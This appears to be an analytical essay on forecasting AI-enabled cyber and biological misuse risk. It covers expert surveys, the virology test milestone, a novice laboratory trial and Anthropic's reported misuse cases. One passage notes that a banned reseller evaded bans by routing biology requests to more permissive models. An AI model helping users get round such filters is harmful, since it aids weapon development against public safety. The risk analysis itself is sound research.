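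The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of passing each stage, because an attack must get through all of them. Suppose there are six stages, and AI raises the chance of passing each from 70% to 80%. The chance of passing all six rises from about 12% to 26%. If AI also increases the number of attackers by half and the attempts per attacker by half, the expected loss grows fivefold. Modest help at every point can therefore greatly increase risk, but small errors in the estimates multiply in the same way.

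Murray and colleagues linked these factors to scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. Nine experts, out of 43 approached, estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, this required 50 estimates per round. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and had a human expert check for implausible answers.

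In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the models of autumn 2025 than without AI. An AI that could solve every task on the two benchmarks would raise losses considerably further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

The simulated experts are the weakest part of the study. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'. The human experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the AI in question became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

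The models also leave out how people respond. If AI makes a kind of attack more profitable, more criminals will take it up, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. These reactions could change the total more than any single factor does.

Still, this work has an advantage over similar estimates for biology, because ransomware attacks are frequent. Researchers could record a forecast of next year's losses, compare it with what businesses report, and correct the model. Righetti's model of biological attacks has much the same structure, but researchers can't expect to correct it that way within a lifetime.

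### Why biology may not follow the same pattern

An attacker can easily repeat a software attack. If an AI agent succeeds three times in ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, since a failure may alert the defenders, but there are always other targets. In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks. At that rate, a novice who learned nothing from failure would need more than a year and a half to make ten attempts and would have only a 40% chance of at least one success.

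A biological attack also requires materials and skilled people. A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering argues in War on the Rocks that releasing an AI-designed virus still requires a trained technician. He sees orders for synthetic DNA as the clearest point to intervene, because the other supplies have too many ordinary uses to reveal what someone is making. But he also says tens of thousands of workers have the necessary skills, so the need for a technician is a much stronger barrier against lone novices than against states.

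He also doubts that holding back the leading chatbots would reduce biological threats as much as cyber threats, because the important tools for designing biological molecules are specialised models that cost far less to build. If he is right, a milestone based on general-purpose models could miss part of the biological risk even if it worked well for cyber risk.

Cybercriminals and bioterrorists also have different motives. Cybercriminals can make money from thousands of victims without wanting to kill anyone, whereas an epidemic is hard to profit from and could reach the attacker's own family. Suppose AI gave every would-be attacker an extra 1% chance of succeeding each year. Among 10,000 cybercriminals, that would mean 100 more successful attacks a year, and the effect would soon be obvious. Among five would-be bioterrorists, it would mean one more every 20 years on average. Seeing no rise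 in biological attacks after a milestone is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than seeing no rise in cyberattacks.

Researchers also cannot make up for the missing attacks with a complete test. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, points out that nobody can test whether AI helps a person build a real bioweapon. For cyber misuse, by contrast, AISI could build an entire corporate network and let a model attack it without hurting anyone.

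The Irish Times reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices. This weakens the argument that terrorists would not think of using AI, but the finding concerns conventional weapons.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are the closest thing to a public record of biological misuse. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that its own platform may have been misused to develop biological weapons.

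- A platform that resold access to AI models served virologists at civilian and military institutions. One request concerned a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude's filters blocked it.
- A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan and analyse work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic thinks they gave limited help, mostly of a clerical kind.
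- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The draft took about an hour.
- A researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the collection also included molecules that could lead to paralysing agents.
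- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

War on the Rocks describes these as cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help "enhancing pathogens or toxins". Anthropic's own account is more cautious. The smallpox-related application focused on weakening a virus, and both toxin projects presented their aims as largely medical. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists, does not assert that they meant harm, and says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat from people using Claude. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

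So there is no biological counterpart to the stolen records in the cyber cases. It would also be difficult to build a series from cases like these, because intent is hard to establish and better filters may push people elsewhere. After Anthropic banned the first platform's accounts, its operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic would therefore see fewer such requests, even if the virologists made just as many.

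The cases also fit the virology milestone poorly. These users were trained scientists who wanted help with planning, analysis and writing, whereas the concern behind the VCT is mainly that a model could replace the experienced colleague a novice lacks. In the bird flu case, the help came from models far weaker than the best available, so the date a leading model passed the test would have been a poor guide to when this kind of use began.

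## What it means that the forecasts were overtaken

The median respondent in the 2025 virology survey expected AI to match the top team of virologists after 2030, but o3 did so in April 2025. Respondents also estimated that the risk would be 1.5% a year once AI reached that milestone. This estimate could still be right if they only underrated the pace of AI, but if they had a harder test in mind, it applies to a more capable AI than o3.

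All 68 respondents were forecasting the same event, so this counts as one miss, however many of them made it. A median date also allows for the event happening earlier. But five years is a large error for a question about a technology that people could already use.

### Why the dates were so late

The forecasts may have been overtaken because forecasters underrate AI progress in general. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Respondents to the virology survey could have seen a similar trend in the public biology tests, most of which Epoch AI described as saturated by mid-2025.

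Biologists may not have been following the progress of language models, though. After finishing the VCT, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all of them said they did not currently use language models in their work. These virologists were not the survey's respondents, but many of the respondents came from similar laboratories.

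Expectations of slow progress can't explain the whole error, because AI was already close to the milestone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed 75% of individual specialists, came out about two months before the survey opened. SecureBio itself had not expected to find that models began outperforming experts in early 2024. It also points out that this lead predates the reasoning models of autumn 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Respondents therefore needed to know what existing models could do, which nobody had published, rather than to foresee reasoning models.

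However, the milestone was matching the top team, and no published result shows that a 2024 model had done so. Anyone with the teams' answers could check by scoring the 2024 models against them. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet did match the best team, the respondents' mistake would have been about what models could already do, and would have had little to do with their views on future progress.

The respondents may also have expected too much of the virologists. Even SecureBio had expected individual experts to do better on the test, and the respondents had less information. This could account for the entire error. Someone who expected the best team to score 80% would still have been waiting for AI to match it in October 2026, when the best published scores were only a little above 60%. That person might have forecast AI's score well and still given a date after 2030 because they overestimated the team's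 score. To show which forecast was wrong, the survey would have needed separate predictions for each score.

The remaining possibility is that respondents read the milestone as something more practical than a set of written questions. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the same broad range, 2030 to 2040, for both the survey's written tests and its practical results. If experts had seen the VCT as a written test, one might expect them to have put it well before the practical results.

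*AI and Biological Risk* quotes the survey's risk estimates for a scenario in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, produced plausible attack plans and helped people obtain the DNA they needed.

| Median yearly risk | Baseline | AI matches the top team on the VCT | AI gives all the practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.7% | 3% |

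The experts' estimate for the test result was about two-thirds of their estimate for the practical help, while for the superforecasters it was less than a quarter. So the experts seem to have treated a good test score as almost equivalent to practical success, perhaps because they imagined a more practical test or because they trusted written tests more. A future survey could distinguish these explanations by showing sample questions to a randomly chosen half of the respondents. If those who saw them gave earlier dates and lower risks, the others had been imagining a harder test.

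The most direct evidence supports two explanations, that much of the ability already existed and that experts would score worse than people assumed. Together, these could account for most of the gap, even if respondents had sensible views about the pace of AI. There is less evidence that people misread the milestone, but that explanation would most undermine the 1.5% figure.

### Programming problems and the laboratory trial

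Other forecasts give some idea of whether the virology error was unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a November and December 2025 survey of its standing panel on AI. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, almost five years early.

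That resembles the virology result, but a reader of the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the median expert was wrong by three. The 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate is about 12% to 62%, which just includes the original forecast. The median also doesn't show that some people expected rapid progress. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 60% for 2030.

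The forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial erred in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The last column of the table shows each group's median forecast for novices with models divided by its median forecast for novices without them.

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
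| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both results, but mainly because they overrated novices without AI. They expected models to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' estimate of AI's proportional effect was closer to the actual effect.

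Much the same is true of the respondents as a whole. If they had known that 6.6% of the internet group would succeed, and had still expected models to multiply success by about 2.3, they would have predicted about 15% for the model group. More than half of the gap between the predicted 27% and the actual 5.2% therefore comes from overrating beginners, and the rest from overrating the models. The second part is uncertain, because the trial was too small to rule out that models double the success rate.

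The evidence that knowing virology makes people worse at this kind of forecast is limited. Only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between their forecasts and everyone else's were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest in more than three-quarters of the samples, which is only suggestive. A ranking across 12 questions is slightly stronger evidence. The 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the chance of a group of 15 containing no virologists would be less than 2%.

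Expertise may be the problem, because someone who has grown cells for twenty years can easily forget how many ways a beginner can ruin them. But the institute itself cautions against drawing definite conclusions from one noisy result.

### Do people underrate scores and overrate effects?

These cases suggest that people underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate what the scores will mean in practice. If so, forecasters should expect milestones sooner than seems natural and react less when AI reaches them.

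Another explanation, that forecasters overrate people, fits the two biological cases equally well. They may have expected too much of virologists on the VCT, and they certainly expected too much of novices in the laboratory. They could have made both errors without misjudging AI in either case. This doesn't explain LiveCodeBench Pro, where the question involved no human score, but that case depends on three programming problems.

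Three cases are too few to decide between these accounts. If errors were equally likely in either direction, forecasts would be too low on both tests and too high on the trial one time in eight. Anyone proposing the pattern has also already seen the results. The institute's earlier findings on mathematics, knowledge and reading add some support, but those errors and the later ones may have the same cause, because a period of unexpectedly fast progress makes forecasts on many tests look too low at once.

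The AI Digest's survey about 2025 doesn't fit the pattern well. The median forecast was too low for computer use, nearly exact for research engineering, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. The respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and had recent scores to work from. The survey may be the more useful comparison because it suggests that people can forecast test scores fairly well when they know the current scores and don't have to look far ahead.

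### One timeline from 2025

*AI and Biological Risk*, published after GPT-5's release in August 2025, gives median dates for four levels of help with biological weapons. Its forecasts incorporate o3's VCT result, so they show what an informed person expected after the virology milestone had passed.

| Whom AI could help, and with what | Median date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, with known weapons | Already passed | Models help with written plans, but no one has published a laboratory trial |
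| Novices, with known weapons | Late 2025 | Disputed |
| Experts, with new weapons | Late 2026 | No developer has declared it |
| Novices, with new weapons | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The first entry was a judgement about the present. The evidence for it included o3's lead over virologists and OpenAI's statement that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Another indicator was that biologists would report routinely using AI. The post says they appeared to do so widely, but SecureBio's virologists had unanimously said they did not.

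Whether AI could help novices by late 2025 depends on what counts as help. OpenAI and Anthropic had already strengthened their precautions. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense judges language models now able to give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the engineering of a pathogen. By these standards, the forecast looks about right. But the Commission doesn't say how many novices could use the guidance successfully, and nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with models from the end of 2025.

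The timeline's forecast for help with new weapons relied partly on METR's time horizons for software tasks. It forecast that AI would complete eight-hour tasks half the time by about April 2026 and more reliably by December. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours is a shaky estimate, but it suggests that software skill has advanced roughly as expected. The post calls software horizons a very weak proxy for biological ability. As of October 2026, Anthropic and its outside reviewers still thought that Claude Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the company's threshold for replacing world-leading experts. The forecast's median date was still a few months away, and missing it by a few months would not make the forecast a bad one.

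The timeline has therefore done better than the virology survey so far, but it is hard to score. Its author admits not knowing exactly what "significant support" means or where to draw the line. A reader could cite the companies' precautions as evidence that the second entry was right, or the trial as evidence that it was wrong.

### An early warning that nobody noticed

The more alarming reading of the episode is that the experts said in advance what would make an epidemic five times as likely, and it had happened before their answers were published. The headline in TIME reflected this reading. AI Frontiers goes further, arguing that the risk has been low because only a few hundred people trained in top virology programmes had the skills and none wanted to cause a pandemic. If language models gave hundreds of millions of people those skills, it says, the chance of an intentional release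 would grow "by orders of magnitude".

The best argument for this reading is that respondents gave their estimates before they knew the result, so they could not have inflated the 1.5% in response to frightening news. A respondent who accepts that AI has passed the milestone also can't keep both original answers. They must either raise their estimate of today's risk or admit that their conditional estimate was too high for a crossing of this kind.

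Which of the two is right depends partly on why the forecast dates were so late. If respondents understood the test and how well virologists would do on it, and were wrong only about the pace of AI, then their conditional estimate still holds and the risk estimate should rise. They should probably also expect the survey's other capabilities sooner. But if the virologists scored lower than respondents had assumed, the risk estimate should rise by less. If respondents had imagined success in a laboratory, most of the 1.5% applies to an event that may not have happened yet. The evidence for the last two possibilities is good enough to make a full fivefold rise doubtful.

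The fivefold rise is also only the experts' estimate. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but the medians quoted in *AI and Biological Risk* show the superforecasters' estimate of the risk less than doubling if AI matches the team. The superforecasters' predictions about the laboratory trial later proved more accurate than the experts'. That doesn't prove they are better at judging the risk of epidemics, and Parry and colleagues found only small differences in risk estimates between people who had predicted the trial well and those who had not. Still, reporting that "forecasters" expected a fivefold rise leaves out the group with the better forecasting record.

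AI Frontiers' version depends on counting everyone with access to a model as someone with a virologist's skills. In the trial, most novices with access still couldn't complete the core tasks. Access is not the same as skill, though it might matter more with better models.

### A poor measure of risk

The opposite reading is that the milestone never measured the danger well. AI passed it, but novices using AI did no better in the laboratory than those without it, and a later group of forecasters put the risk at the same 0.3% as before.

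A biosecurity expert might add that lack of skill was never the only thing preventing attacks. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed practitioners with decades of laboratory experience, who named nine factors that keep biological weapons rare. One is that they are impractical. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and vaccinating their own side first would reveal the plan. For almost any purpose, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so it may not make attackers much more likely to choose biology.

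This is a good argument about attackers with a specific goal. It is weaker for people who want to kill indiscriminately, and it doesn't apply to accidents, which the survey's question also covered. Olvera accepts that economic upheaval could create new kinds of attacker and that automated laboratories could reduce the skill required. Her practitioners' view is therefore a reason to expect risk to rise less than one would predict from the number of newly skilled people, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much less.

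It is also too convenient to declare a test irrelevant once AI has passed it. If people do this every time, no result will ever count as a warning. The criticism is fairer from someone who made it beforehand. Peppin and colleagues objected in 2024 to treating what a model knows as a measure of the whole risk, so they can fairly repeat the point now. Respondents who had tied a fivefold rise in risk to the same test have less standing to dismiss it.

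The trial doesn't show that the milestone was irrelevant, either. It tested novices, while the first people to benefit may be those with some training. Cai reports that his team has validated AI-generated protocols in real laboratories, which supports the view that models can give correct advice but doesn't show that a beginner could use it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice has also improved since the trial. If novices do much better with 2026 models, the virology milestone will look like a signal that came a year or two early. Otherwise, the case that it was a poor measure will be much stronger.

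On present evidence, the milestone seems to justify raising the estimated risk, but by much less than the experts raised it. It tested one ability a useful coach would need, and AI has that ability. The experts' larger increase depended on assuming that an AI with this ability would also have most of the others.

### Asking again, sooner and with consequences

The institute could learn a good deal by surveying the original 68 respondents again. Most of Parry and colleagues' respondents answered a second round, so people are willing to return. Respondents should first give a new risk estimate without any reminder of o3's result, then learn the teams' scores and the model's, and then estimate again. Otherwise, nobody could separate the effect of the milestone from that of everything else respondents had read since early 2025. They should also say which of their original assumptions they now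 think were wrong.

Shorter horizons would help too. An organiser could ask what AI and the team will each score within the next six months, instead of asking for the year in which AI will match the team. The results would quickly show whether forecasters were misjudging AI or people. The institute already surveys its standing panel on AI every month, so it wouldn't need to wait years to correct a mistake.

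Short horizons don't prevent overconfidence, however. After learning the trial's outcome, respondents predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if researchers repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. If 77 people used models in the repeat, only exactly five successes would fall within that range. Even if the true success rate were 7%, this would happen less than one time in five. The range shows how much respondents agreed, and each may have been less certain than it implies, but such close agreement suggests that they were all relying on the same noisy result.

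Organisers should also decide beforehand what will happen if AI passes the milestone. They could commit to a new survey within three months and a laboratory trial within a year, and a funder could set aside the money for both. Respondents could give separate risk estimates for AI passing the milestone early or late, and for the human team scoring 40% or 80%. When o3 matched the virologists in 2025, the institute had a risk estimate for AI matching the top team, but none for AI doing so five years early against a team that might have scored far lower than expected.
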